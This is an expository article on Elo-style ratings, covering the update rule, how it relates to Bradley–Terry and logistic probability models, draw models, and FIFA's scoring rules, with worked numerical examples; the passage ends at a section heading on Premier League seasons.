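# Elo-style ratings from pairwise results, and when they imply a probability model

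## How an Elo-style rating works

An Elo-style rating is a single number that estimates a competitor's strength from results against other competitors. After every contest, it rises if the result was better than the two competitors' ratings implied and falls if it was worse. The name comes from Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master who designed the system for American chess players around 1960. Chess federations still use such ratings to rank their members, FIFA uses them to rank national football teams, and researchers have applied them to AI systems.

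### The update

After each contest, whoever keeps the ratings computes, for each of the two competitors,

new rating = old rating + K × (score − expected score).

The score is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. (A draw counts as one half, which turns out to be less innocent than it looks.) The step size K is the largest number of points that one result can move a rating; Elo reported values between 10 and 32 in chess practice. The expected score is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the two ratings before the contest. In chess the usual formula is

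expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the competitor's own rating minus the opponent's.

Suppose a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1500, and K is 20 for both. Then D is 100, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and the favourite's expected score is 1/1.562, or 0.640. The opponent's is 0.360. If the favourite wins, their rating rises by 20 × (1 − 0.640) = 7.2 points, to 1607.2. If they lose, it falls by 20 × 0.640 = 12.8 points, to 1587.2. Because the two actual scores add up to 1, as do the two expected scores, and both players have the same K, the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, and their combined rating stays at 3100.

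The unequal stakes keep the ratings in line with results. Suppose the two played 100 games and their ratings stayed fixed until the end. A favourite who won 64 games would gain 64 × 7.2 = 460.8 points and lose 36 × 12.8 = 460.8, for a net change of zero. With 70 wins, the favourite would gain a net 120 points, which is the right direction, since 1600 was evidently too low relative to 1500. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, described this in terms of risk, with the points that two players stand to lose in the same ratio as their chances of scoring. Here that ratio is 12.8 to 7.2, or about 1.78 to 1.

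In practice, ratings change after every game or event, so the number of points at stake changes too. After the favourite wins once, the gap is 114.4 points, the favourite's expected score has risen to 0.659, and a second win adds only 6.8 points to the favourite's rating.

### Only differences count, and the unit is arbitrary

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a pair at 2600 and 2500 would have the same expected scores and exchange the same points as a pair at 1600 and 1500. More generally, adding the same constant to every rating does not change how the system behaves (Király and Qian, *Modelling Competitive Sports*, 2017). The familiar chess numbers are a convention. Elo kept the existing 200-point classes, four-digit ratings and 2000 reference point because players were used to them. A rating of 1600 therefore has meaning only relative to other ratings from the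 same pool of competitors, and a 1600 in one federation may not indicate the same strength as a 1600 in another.

The unit is a matter of choice as well. With the constant 400 and base 10, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Most of the mathematics is tidier with the base of natural logarithms, e, and the conversion takes one line:

10^(D/400) = e^(D × ln 10 / 400) = e^(D/173.7).

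The logistic function, L(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The expected score is L(D/s), where the scale s is 400/ln 10, or about 173.7. For the running pair, D/s is 100/173.7, or about 0.576, and L(0.576) is 0.640, as before.

The constant matters when comparing rating gaps across systems. FIFA uses 600 where FIDE, the world chess federation, uses 400 (Szczecinski and Djebbi, 2019, *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*). With s = 600/ln 10 = 260.6, a 100-point lead yields an expected score of 0.595, and a football team needs a 150-point lead to reach the 0.640 that a chess player gets from 100 points.

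### Where the rule came from

In 1959 the president of the United States Chess Federation named a committee, chaired by Elo, to review the federation's ratings. The system then in use, by Kenneth Harkness, could lower a player's rating after a perfect score. Its main formula rated a player's performance in an event as the average rating of the opponents plus 50 points for each win and minus 50 for each loss. A player rated 2000 who beat five opponents averaging 1500 would get a performance of 1750. Because the rating was an average of recent performances, it would drop. Elo noted that a weak player could likewise gain by losing every game. The federation has used Elo's replacement since 1960, and FIDE adopted it in 1970. György Karoly and Roger Cook independently built a system on the same principles for the New South Wales Chess Association at almost the same time as Elo.

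Elo's original system based its expected-score curve on the normal distribution, not the logistic. Elo assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game around an average, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 points. The difference between two players' performances is then also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 points. A player who is 100 points stronger on average therefore outperforms the opponent with probability 0.638.

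Elo also worked out the logistic alternative, and the constant 400 comes from a coincidence in that calculation. Under the bell curve, a lead of one 200-point class gives odds of about 3.170 to 1. The square root of 10 is 3.162. Odds of √10 for every 200 points are odds of 10 for every 400, so the two curves could share a scale almost exactly. For calculation by hand the American federation had for a time used a still cruder device, a straight line, with every difference above 350 points treated as 350. Elo tabulated all three:

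| Rating difference | Gaussian curve | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.638 | 0.640 | 0.625 |
| 200 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.750 |
| 400 | 0.923 | 0.909 | 0.938 |
| 600 | 0.983 | 0.969 | 0.938 |

The Gaussian and logistic curves give nearly the same odds for evenly matched players, but at a gap of 600 points the Gaussian gives odds of about 58 to 1 and the logistic about 31 to 1. Elo thought the logistic curve might describe such large gaps better. It was also easier to program, because it could be written as a formula instead of a lookup table. By the book's second edition, in 1986, both federations had computerised their ratings with the logistic curve.

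FIFA adopted the method for its ranking of men's national football teams in 2018. In AI evaluation, a contest is typically a comparison of two systems' answers to the same request. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024), a mathematical study of the Elo update, cites work on rating language models this way.

### What a probability model adds

A probability model is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible result before a contest. The probabilities add up to 1, and they usually depend on unknown quantities, such as the players' strengths, that must be estimated from results. Such a rule can be wrong. If it gives a player a 64% chance of winning each of a thousand games and the player wins 500, there is a problem with either the rule or the strengths put into it.

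Any method that gives each competitor a number can rank them, because sorting the numbers gives an order. Ranking therefore doesn't strictly require a probability model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) explains that statistical models differ from other methods because they get these numbers by defining the probability that one competitor is preferred to another.

The best-known model of this kind is the Bradley–Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. People have since applied it well beyond games; *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) mentions studies of consumer choice and of dominance among animals. In its usual form, which *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) also adopts, each competitor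 has a positive strength π, and

probability that i beats j = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

If one player has a strength of 16 and another has a strength of 9, the stronger player wins with probability 16/25, or 0.64, under the Bradley–Terry model. Multiplying the natural logarithm of each strength by s = 173.7 converts the strengths to ratings. The ratings differ by 173.7 × ln(16/9), or almost exactly 100 points, the same gap as in the running example. In terms of ratings, the Bradley–Terry probability of a win is L(D/s), the same expression as the chess expected score.

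The same expression appears in the update and the model, but D means something different in each. In the update, D is the gap between two provisional numbers that will change after the game. In the model, D is the gap between two fixed strengths that nobody can observe, and the formula is a claim about how results come about. This claim implies, for example, that odds multiply along a chain of players. If a 1600 player has odds of 1.78 to 1 against a 1500 player, who has the same odds against a 1400 player, then the 1600 player must have odds of 1.78 × 1.78, or 3.16 to 1, against the 1400 player. That is a winning probability of 0.760, which a long enough series of games could show to be false.

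### Measuring how well a model fits

To compare different guesses about the strengths, a statistician asks how probable each guess makes the results that actually occurred. Suppose the running pair play three games and the favourite wins two. If the games are independent of one another once the strengths are fixed, a gap of 100 points gives that particular sequence a probability of 0.64 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.147. Products like this soon become tiny, so the usual practice is to add logarithms. The sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the observed results is the log-likelihood, and here it is

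ln 0.64 + ln 0.64 + ln 0.36 = −0.446 − 0.446 − 1.022 = −1.914.

A higher log-likelihood (closer to zero) means a better fit. A gap of zero, which makes every game a coin flip, gets 3 × ln 0.5 = −2.079, so a gap of 100 points fits the three results better than no gap. The best value is −1.910, at a gap of about 120 points, where the model's winning probability equals the two-thirds that the favourite actually scored. This is only slightly better than the value at 100 points, as expected with only three games. If the favourite had won all three, there would be no best gap, because the log-likelihood would keep rising towards zero as the gap grew. Elo ran into the same difficulty, because the formula for rating a player on a single event gives no definite answer for a perfect score.

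The log-likelihood grows more negative with every game, so it is hard to use for comparing forecasts over records of different lengths. Dividing by the number of games and dropping the minus sign gives the log-score, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If the 0.64 was a forecast fixed before the three games, its log-score is 1.914/3 = 0.638. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.693. The comparison is fair only if the ratings behind a forecast don't already reflect the result. Szczecinski (2026) observes in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* that the Elo update meets this condition automatically, since each match affects only later ratings and can therefore serve as a test of the earlier ones.

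Log-scores, where lower is better, are closer together than one might expect because the games are so uncertain. If a favourite wins 64% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0.64 will average 0.653 in the long run, while one who always says 0.50 will average 0.693. A forecaster who always says 0.80 picks the same, correct favourites as the first but will average 0.722, which is worse than always saying 0.50.

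### Running the update without a model

Elo-style ratings can be kept without a probability model. In what Szczecinski calls the practitioner's version, the expected score only has to rise with the rating difference, approach 0 and 1 at the extremes, and add up to 1 across the two sides. The published rules of FIDE and FIFA use the term "expected score" without naming a model from which to calculate an expectation. Király and Qian accordingly class the original system as a heuristic, and they find it unsatisfactory that Elo justifies the update by saying its logic "is evident without algebraic demonstration".

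Elo first assumed that performances follow a bell curve, but later called this assumption "superfluous". Elo argued that one could take the update as an axiom with any reasonable curve, and that repeated use would produce rating differences that conform to that curve. This last claim is doubtful. The straight line, the Gaussian and the logistic curve cannot all be right about a gap of 600 points, yet the update works with any of them and usually puts the players in a sensible order. Ratings can order players sensibly and still give forecasts worse than a coin flip. Since the update doesn't need a probability model, when its output can be read as probabilities is a separate question.

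## Checking the update against a probability model for wins and losses

Elo's update can use any sensible increasing curve, but a probability model for wins and losses has its own rule for revising the players' strengths after a game. If that rule matches Elo's, the ratings can be read as estimates of the players' strengths in the model. A few lines of calculus show which curves meet this condition.

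### The slope of a single result

Let z be the first player's strength minus the second player's, and let P(z) be the probability that the first player wins. Assume that P rises smoothly with z and that swapping the players swaps their chances, so that P(−z) = 1 − P(z). Write the result as y, which is 1 if the first player wins and 0 if they lose. The log-likelihood of this one game is

ℓ = y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P).

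Only one term ever counts: ln P after a win and ln(1 − P) after a loss. The next step is to ask how fast ℓ changes as the first player's strength increases. The derivative of ln P is P′/P, where P′ is the slope of the curve at z, and the derivative of ln(1 − P) is −P′/(1 − P). Therefore

slope of ℓ = y P′/P − (1 − y) P′/(1 − P).

Over the common denominator P(1 − P), the numerator is P′ × [y(1 − P) − (1 − y)P]. The two yP terms in the bracket cancel, leaving y − P, and so

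slope of ℓ = (y − P) × P′/(P(1 − P)).

The factor y − P is the actual result minus the expected one, as in Elo's update. The fraction is a weight that depends on the difference between the players' strengths but not on who won. The second player's strength enters z with a minus sign, so their slope has the same size and the opposite sign. Everyone else's slope is zero because their strengths don't appear in the formula.

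Gradient ascent is a standard way of finding the highest point of a function: work out which direction is uphill, take a small step that way, and repeat. Applied to a whole record of games, it would add up the slopes from all of them before each step. Stochastic gradient ascent takes shortcuts. As Szczecinski and Djebbi set out, it takes one step per game, uses the slope from that game alone, and starts from wherever the previous game left the strengths. With a step size α, the rule is

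new strength = old strength + α × (y − P) × weight.

If the weight is the same for every z, it can be merged with α into a single constant, and the result is Elo's update. Otherwise, the two rules differ.

### Why only the logistic curve fits

The weight has a simple meaning. The log-odds of a win are ln(P/(1 − P)), and their derivative is P′/P + P′/(1 − P), which equals P′/(P(1 − P)). So the weight is the rate at which the log-odds grow with the difference in strength. A constant weight means that the log-odds follow a straight line:

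ln(P/(1 − P)) = z/s + b,

for some positive s and some b. Solving for P gives P = L(z/s + b). Since evenly matched players must each win half the time, b is zero, and only the logistic function L(z/s) remains. (Dropping the symmetry requirement allows other values of b, which is one way to represent a home advantage.)

The scale s stays free, so FIDE's constant of 400 and FIFA's 600 both pass the test. The argument rules out any symmetric curve with a different shape. This doesn't mean the logistic curve describes chess or football better than other curves do. Another curve can have its own valid stochastic gradient rule, but that rule will contain a varying weight and so won't be Elo's.

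Király and Qian worked out the slope for the logistic case in 2017 and interpreted K as the step size of a gradient method. They described the version with one step per game as Elo's original rule. That description is right for the logistic form but not for the Gaussian form that Elo used first. In 2019, Szczecinski and Djebbi derived the same update from maximum likelihood, which chooses the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Szczecinski's 2026 paper gives the general weight and proves that no other curve works.

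People who work in machine learning may know the same calculation as logistic regression, the usual statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. EloGrad's *Elo as Logistic Regression*, which documents a software package for ratings, shows how to lay out the data. Each game is a row with a column for every player, containing 1 for the first player, −1 for the opponent and 0 for everyone else. The fitted coefficients are the strengths. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024), a paper on ranking AI agents, makes the same connection through the error measure used to train classifiers, which is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed. (That is why some authors speak of gradient descent where others speak of ascent.)

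### The running example and the stray factor of s

For the logistic curve, the calculation is simplest in natural units, where one unit of strength equals s = 173.7 rating points and the weight is exactly 1. The pair in the running example is 0.576 units apart, and the favourite's winning probability is still 0.640.

If the favourite wins, the slope is 1 − 0.640 = 0.360. As a check, adding 0.01 to the favourite's strength raises the log-likelihood of the win from −0.4462 to −0.4426, or by about 0.36 × 0.01. With K = 20, the step size in natural units is K/s = 20/173.7 = 0.115, so the favourite's strength rises by 0.115 × 0.360 = 0.0414. Multiplying by 173.7 converts this to 7.2 points, the same as Elo's formula gives. The opponent's rating falls by the same amount, and the two changes together raise the log-likelihood of the win from −0.446 to −0.417.

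Readers who repeat the derivation in rating points often find an extra factor of s and wonder where it went. One point is only 1/173.7 of a natural unit, so the log-likelihood changes much less per point than per unit. On the point scale,

slope of ℓ = (y − P)/s,

which is 0.360/173.7 = 0.00207 for the favourite's win. A programmer who took Elo's K of 20 and multiplied it by this slope would move the rating by 0.04 points, not 7.2. To get 7.2, the multiplier has to be K × s, or about 3,474. The following descriptions of the favourite's gain are all equivalent:

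| What the step multiplies | Value after the win | Multiplier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope in natural units | 0.360 | K/s = 0.115 | 0.0414 units |
| Result minus expected score, in Elo's formula | 0.360 | K = 20 | 7.2 points |
| Slope on the point scale | 0.00207 | K × s = 3,474 | 7.2 points |

Most of the confusion comes from using one symbol for more than one of these multipliers. Szczecinski and Djebbi acknowledge that they absorb the 1/s into the step "with abuse of notation". EloGrad keeps the conversion visible, with K equal to the natural step times 400/ln 10. Because of this conversion, K can't be interpreted without knowing the scale. On FIFA's scale, where s is 260.6, a K of 20 would be a natural step of 0.077.

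### What goes wrong with the Gaussian curve

Elo's first expected-score curve was Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is now the rating difference divided by 283 points. The weight is then the height of the bell curve at z divided by Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)), which varies with z. Szczecinski and Tihon (2021) derived this weight in *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* and concluded that Elo's original rule was not the stochastic gradient rule for the Gaussian model.

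The table shows how omitting the weight changes the update for a favourite who loses, again with K = 20. The last column multiplies Elo's plain update by the weight, rescaled so that the two updates are equal for evenly matched players.

| z | Gap in points | Favourite's winning probability | Weight | Points lost, plain update | Points lost, with weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.60 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
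| 1 | 283 | 0.841 | 1.81 | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| 2 | 566 | 0.977 | 2.43 | 19.5 | 29.7 |

The plain update gives lopsided matches too little influence, by a factor of about 1.5 at a gap of 566 points, because the log-odds under the Gaussian curve grow faster than a straight line. The favourite's odds are 5.3 to 1 at z = 1 and 43 to 1 at z = 2, where linear growth in the log-odds would give only 28 to 1. A small change in a large gap therefore changes the probability of an upset proportionally more than it would under the logistic curve, and a maximum-likelihood method accounts for this.

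Two players' expected gains and losses cancel at the same rating gap with or without the weight, because at any given gap the weight is the same for wins and losses. Leaving it out does change how much each opponent counts when results against different opponents imply different ratings, but this effect is tiny for players close in strength. For the pair in the running example, the Gaussian weight is 1.62, within 2% of its value for an even match.

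Szczecinski thinks the discrepancy matters little in practice, because a method that takes one step per game is approximate anyway. A simulation by Szczecinski and Tihon gives some support to the idea that the choice of curve is secondary. They generated 1,000 games among 20 players from a Gaussian model, repeated this 5,000 times, and compared ratings derived from the Gaussian model with ratings derived from the logistic one. Both models' estimated probabilities were about equally close to the true ones. But they computed the ratings with a more elaborate method that also tracks uncertainty, and used the correct slope for each model, so the experiment didn't test the Gaussian curve with the plain update.

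The American federation's old straight line does worse. Its weight is more than four times as large just below the 350-point limit as at zero. Beyond the limit the line is flat, so P′ is zero and a likelihood-based update would leave both ratings unchanged. The plain update would still deduct about 19 points from a favourite who lost.

### Two ways to read the same rule

Szczecinski's practitioner treats the update as a feedback rule and the curve as a design choice. This reading has mathematical support. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* proves that, for a broad class of smooth rising curves, the ratings settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation, which concentrates around the players' true skills as K shrinks. The proof doesn't require the curve to be logistic. It does assume that skills are fixed and that average results follow the same curve as the one in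 the update, so it doesn't justify using any curve with any data.

Even with the wrong curve for a likelihood, the plain update goes uphill on something. For an expected-score curve G, let A be a function whose derivative is G. Then the slope of

y × z − A(z)

is y − G(z), which is exactly Elo's gap between result and expectation. Because G rises, this objective is concave, meaning that it has no false peaks on which an uphill method could get stuck. For the logistic curve in natural units, A(z) is ln(1 + e^z), and the objective is the log-likelihood itself. For the Gaussian curve it is a different function, and no choice of constants turns it into the logarithms of a win probability and a loss probability that add up to 1. (Szczecinski uses the same device, integrating the update, on games with more than two outcomes.)

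The statistician instead starts with fixed but unknown strengths and a formula for the probability of each result, and derives the update as a way to estimate the strengths with little computation as games come in. Such methods are called "online" because they revise an estimate after each observation, and they need not keep the old data. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, gives chess, online games and evaluations of language models as settings where comparisons arrive one after another and refitting to all the data each time takes a lot of computation.

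Under this reading, the statistician can test choices that the practitioner usually makes by habit. K becomes a step size, which the statistician can choose by testing forecasts on games not used for tuning. Király and Qian note that home advantage becomes another coefficient to estimate, and that when all the games are fitted together, no starting rating has to be invented for newcomers. The statistician also expects ratings to contain errors, whereas the practitioner tends to treat the published number as the player's strength.

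Practitioners can fairly defend Elo's simple rule on the grounds that anyone can check a rating change with a calculator. Statisticians have proposed many refined alternatives, but Szczecinski, who has proposed some of them, concedes that none has displaced Elo's rule.

With only wins and losses, though, the two readings are harder to distinguish than they seem, because the average of a quantity that is 1 after a win and 0 after a loss is the probability of a win. Anyone who takes "expected score" literally has therefore adopted a probability model, whichever curve they use. This no longer holds once a game can end in a draw.

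### Limits of the equivalence

A model can be fitted even to data it describes badly. Suppose that A beats B in 64% of their games, B beats C in 64%, and A beats C in 70%. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so A should beat C in 76%. If each pair plays 100 games, the best-fitting ratings place A 83 points above B, and B 83 points above C. The fitted probabilities are then 61.7% for A against B and for B against C, and 72.3% for A against C, all of which differ from the actual win rates.

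A's expected total nevertheless matches the actual total of 134 wins exactly. The two totals match for every player at the maximum of the log-likelihood, because the slopes from a player's games must add up to zero there, and each slope is the result minus the expected score. (Király and Qian describe the first quantity in this sum as wins minus losses, but differentiating gives wins alone.) So agreement between a player's total score and total expected score is no evidence that the model is true. A check has to compare quantities that the fit doesn't force to agree, such as actual and expected results between particular pairs.

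Nor does going uphill after every game mean reaching the top. For the running pair's three games with two wins for the favourite, the best-fitting gap was about 120 points, and the order of the results makes no difference to it. Elo's update with K = 20, starting from a gap of 100, gives these gaps:

| Order of results for the favourite | Final gap |
|---|---|
| Win, win, loss | 101.0 |
| Loss, win, win | 105.1 |

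If both players had started with the same rating, the first sequence would have left them only 17 points apart. After so few games, the final gap depends far more on the starting ratings than on the results.

Taking larger steps doesn't solve the problem, because a slope gives the direction to move but little information about how far. EloGrad's software adds up the changes from all games on the same date before applying them, which is harmless when each player has a game or two. But in the earlier case of 100 games at fixed ratings, 70 wins raised the favourite's rating by 120 points and lowered the opponent's by the same amount, so the gap grew from 100 to 340. The gap that best fits 70 wins out of 100 is 147.

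One remedy is to shrink the step as games accumulate. According to Stanford's slides, Elo's update converges to the maximum-likelihood estimate if the steps decrease suitably. Steps proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualify because their sum is infinite, which lets the ratings move any distance, and the sum of their squares is finite, which makes the random errors die out. To reach the maximum for a fixed record of games, one must draw games from it repeatedly; a single pass through a short record is not enough. Shrinking steps also make the ratings slow to reflect a player's improvement, which is a reason to keep K constant in live competition.

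Another remedy is to discard an early stretch of games and average each player's rating over the rest. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) proves that, for updates with a constant step under the Bradley–Terry model, these averages come close to the true strengths with high probability. In many settings, the guaranteed accuracy nearly matches that of methods that process all the games together. The proof requires fixed strengths, a cap on ratings, and a step size suited to the number of games, and it gives no comparable guarantee for the latest rating of a player with a short record. *Elo Ratings and the Sports Model* (Aldous, 2017) found little basic research on how accurate such ratings are, and reported simulations that cast doubt on the common claim that 30 matches are enough for an accurate rating.

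Finally, the Bradley–Terry formula computes probabilities from true strengths, but current ratings contain errors, and with a constant K those errors never disappear. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti add that even a player's long-run average rating generally differs somewhat from the true strength. A large rating gap often partly reflects one player's good luck and the other's bad luck, in which case the favourite will win less often than the formula implies. In the running pair, the favourite's win probability is 0.640 if the model holds and the true gap is 100 points, but it may well be lower if 100 is only the difference between current ratings.

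## Scoring draws and graded results

Elo's update counts a draw as half a point for each side and is otherwise unchanged. If the 1600 player in the running example draws with the 1500 player, the favourite's rating changes by 20 × (0.5 − 0.640) = −2.8 points, and the opponent gains 2.8. This seems fair, since the favourite was expected to score more than half a point.

It gets harder when someone asks how likely the draw was. The expected score is now

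expected score = P(win) + ½ × P(draw),

and this single number doesn't determine three probabilities, even though they must add up to 1. An expected score of 0.64 could mean 64% wins and no draws, 54% wins and 20% draws, or 28% wins and 72% draws. People often read 0.64 as the favourite's chance of winning, which Szczecinski and Roatis (2022), in *FIFA ranking*, call a common confusion. It is right only if draws never happen. A forecaster who reads it this way gives draws a probability of zero, and the first draw produces an infinite log-score.

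### The draw model behind the half point

Elo gave no formula for the probability of a draw, but it is possible to work backwards from the update and find one. Let x be the rating difference divided by s, so that p = L(x) is the expected score. If the update is stochastic gradient ascent on some log-likelihood, then the log-likelihood of a result with score r must have the slope b × (r − p), where b is a positive constant that the step size can absorb. Integrating this slope gives

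b × r × x − b × ln(1 + e^x) + a constant,

and taking the exponential gives the probability of the result,

P(r) = C_r × e^(b r x) / (1 + e^x)^b,

with a positive constant C_r for each of the three results. The three probabilities must add up to 1 for every x. Writing u for e^x, this means

C_0 + C_½ × u^(b/2) + C_1 × u^b = (1 + u)^b.

When u is small, the right side is approximately 1 + bu. The left side must therefore also start with a constant and a multiple of u, so b/2 has to be 1. With b = 2 the right side is 1 + 2u + u², which makes the constants 1, 2 and 1. Since p = u/(1 + u), the model is

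P(win) = p², P(draw) = 2p(1 − p), P(loss) = (1 − p)².

Szczecinski and Djebbi pointed out in 2019 that Elo's rule, with draws scored as half a point, implies a model in which a win, draw and loss have probabilities p², 2p(1 − p) and (1 − p)², where p is Elo's expected score. The model gives the same expected score, since p² + p(1 − p) = p. The slopes of the three log-likelihoods are 2(1 − p), 1 − 2p and −2p, each exactly twice Elo's gap between result and expectation, so the update is still exact stochastic gradient ascent.

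We can picture the model as a match of two independent games without draws, where the first player wins each game with probability p. Winning both games counts as a win, and winning one counts as a draw. For the running pair, with p = 0.640, the favourite wins with probability 0.41, draws with probability 0.46 and loses with probability 0.13. The favourite is therefore 3.16 times as likely to win as to lose, although its expected score is only 1.78 times its opponent's.

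When two players are equal, p is one half and the model gives a draw a probability of 50%. Changing K or s doesn't alter this, because the scale s affects only how quickly draws become rarer as the rating gap grows. About a quarter of matches in English football's Premier League end in draws, so someone using these probabilities to forecast football will expect far too many.

### More than three outcomes

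Some competitions grade their results more finely. A volleyball match has six possible outcomes, since either side can win 3–0, 3–1 or 3–2. An organiser who wants to reward clear wins can give these outcomes scores between 0 and 1 and run the same update.

Suppose there are n + 1 outcomes, numbered from 0 for the worst to n for the best, and each has a different score. The calculation for draws now requires

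the sum of C_r × u^(b r) over all outcomes = (1 + u)^b.

The left side has finitely many terms. The expansion of the right side stops only if b is a whole number, and then it contains every power of u from 0 to b exactly once. So b must equal n, and the scores must be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. In other words, the update has an exact probability model only if the scores are evenly spaced. That model is the binomial distribution,

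P(outcome y) = (n choose y) × p^y × (1 − p)^(n − y),

which is the probability of winning y out of n independent games. Szczecinski proved this result in 2026.

Evenly spaced scores don't make the binomial model realistic. If volleyball results are scored 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the model gives each of two equal teams a 1/32 chance, about 3%, of winning 3–0. If every set were a fair coin flip, the chance would be 1/8.

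Uneven scores have no exact model at all. Take four outcomes with scores of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. The left side has the powers 0, b/4, 3b/4 and b. The lowest positive power must again be 1, so b is 4 and the available terms are 1, u, u³ and u⁴. But

(1 + u)⁴ = 1 + 4u + 6u² + 4u³ + u⁴,

and no outcome can supply the term 6u². With any other value of b, the lowest positive power on the left would not be 1. If one keeps b = 4 and the other binomial coefficients anyway, the four probabilities for equal players add up to only 10/16. The missing 6/16 belongs to a fifth outcome, with a score of 0.5, that this competition doesn't have.

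### What the update optimises with uneven scores

The update still runs with uneven scores, and it still goes uphill on a well-behaved objective. For a result with score r, that objective is

r × ln p + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p).

A score of 0.75 counts as three quarters of a win and one quarter of a loss. The resulting objective is concave, like the one for the Gaussian curve, but exponentiating it doesn't give probabilities that add up to 1. Szczecinski concludes that the update doesn't maximise a likelihood, because there is no probability model to define one.

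If the average score at each true rating gap follows the logistic curve, then r − p, the actual score minus the predicted score, averages zero when the rating gaps are right, whatever the probabilities of the individual outcomes. The ratings can therefore settle around sensible values without a full probability model, but they can't provide the probability of any particular outcome.

FIFA's rules for penalty shoot-outs cause a different problem. The winner scores 0.75 and the loser scores 0.5, the same as for a draw. These scores add up to 1.25 instead of 1, so the match adds K/4 points to the teams' combined rating. In a World Cup final, where K is 60, if the teams have equal ratings, the winner gains 15 points and the loser loses none. No model based only on the rating difference can justify this, however the scores are spaced. Raising one team's rating by a point changes the difference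 exactly as lowering the other's by a point does, so the slopes for the two ratings must add up to zero, and FIFA's two updates don't.

Another FIFA rule also creates points, by stopping teams from losing any in the knockout stage of a competition. Szczecinski and Roatis counted 124 matches between June 2018 and October 2021 in which one or both rules applied. These matches added 1,739 points to an initial total of 254,680. Giving the loser of a shoot-out 0.25 would stop the shoot-out rule from adding to this inflation. Knockout matches can't end in a draw, so their possible scores would then be 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, the set that has no probability model.

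Even spacing is necessary only for those who insist on the logistic curve for the expected score. An organiser who is willing to change the curve can keep uneven scores and still have an exact model. Szczecinski uses

P(r) = e^(a_r + r x) / (the sum of the same expression over all outcomes),

where the constants a_r control how common each outcome is. The slope of ln P(r) is r minus the average score under the model, so the update is again the actual score minus the expected one. For Premier League football, Szczecinski gives an example with scores of 0, 0.22, 0.5, 0.78 and 1 for a loss by three or more goals, a loss by one or two, a draw, a win by one or two, and a win by three or more. The update takes a little more computation, because the expected score now depends on the probabilities of all five outcomes.

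### Giving draws their own parameter

With only wins, draws and losses, this approach gives a model that Roger Davidson proposed in 1970. It has one extra parameter, κ, which controls how common draws are:

P(win) = e^(x/2) / Z, P(draw) = κ / Z, P(loss) = e^(−x/2) / Z,

where Z = e^(x/2) + κ + e^(−x/2). With κ = 0 there are no draws, and the Bradley–Terry model returns. With κ = 2 and s halved, the result is the model implied by Elo's half points. Whatever the value of κ, the odds of a win against a loss are e^x, so the Bradley–Terry model holds for the games that somebody wins.

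Between equal players, the probability of a draw is κ/(2 + κ), so a draw rate of d requires κ = 2d/(1 − d). For example, κ is 0.67 for a draw rate of 25% and 1 for a rate of one third.

Szczecinski and Djebbi derived the stochastic gradient update for this model and called it κ-Elo. It keeps the form of Elo's update, with an expected score of (e^(x/2) + κ/2) / Z, which equals P(win) + ½ P(draw). Changing κ also changes the expected score for a given rating difference. If s stays at 173.7 and κ is 0.7, the favourite in the running pair has an expected score of 0.605 instead of 0.640. Dividing s by 1 + κ/2 restores the original curve for closely matched players.

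An older remedy, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, sets a threshold h. Each game has a random difference in performance, and if this difference is too small in either direction, the game is a draw:

P(win) = L(x − h), P(loss) = L(−x − h), and a draw takes the rest.

The gradient update for this model is also easy to compute, but it is no longer proportional to the difference between a score and an expected score. A player's rating rises in proportion to 1 − P(win) after a win, falls in proportion to 1 − P(loss) after a loss, and changes in proportion to P(loss) − P(win) after a draw. No value of h gives the model implied by Elo's scoring of a draw as half a point, so Szczecinski and Djebbi built on Davidson's model, though they don't claim that it fits results better.

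The table compares the models for the pair in the running example. The scale in each row is adjusted to keep the favourite's expected score at 0.64, and the Rao–Kupper threshold is set so that equal players draw as often as they do with κ = 0.7.

| Model | Win | Draw | Loss | Draws between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by Elo's half points | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Davidson, κ = 1 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 33% |
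| Davidson, κ = 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 26% |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 26% |

With Elo's update, the favourite's rating changes by almost the same amount after any given result under all four models, but the favourite's chance of losing is nearly twice as high in the last two rows as in the first. The choice between Davidson and Rao–Kupper makes little difference here.

The logistic curve is also a good approximation to the expected score in Davidson's model when draws aren't too common. With κ = 0.7 and the adjusted scale, a lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.900, compared with 0.909 on the logistic curve. This helps explain why Elo ratings work reasonably well in football despite the unrealistic draw rate they imply. If equal players drew 90% of their games, however, κ would be 18. With the curves matched in the same way, a lead of 200 points would then give 0.973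 in Davidson's model and only 0.760 on the logistic curve.

### Ten seasons of the Premier League

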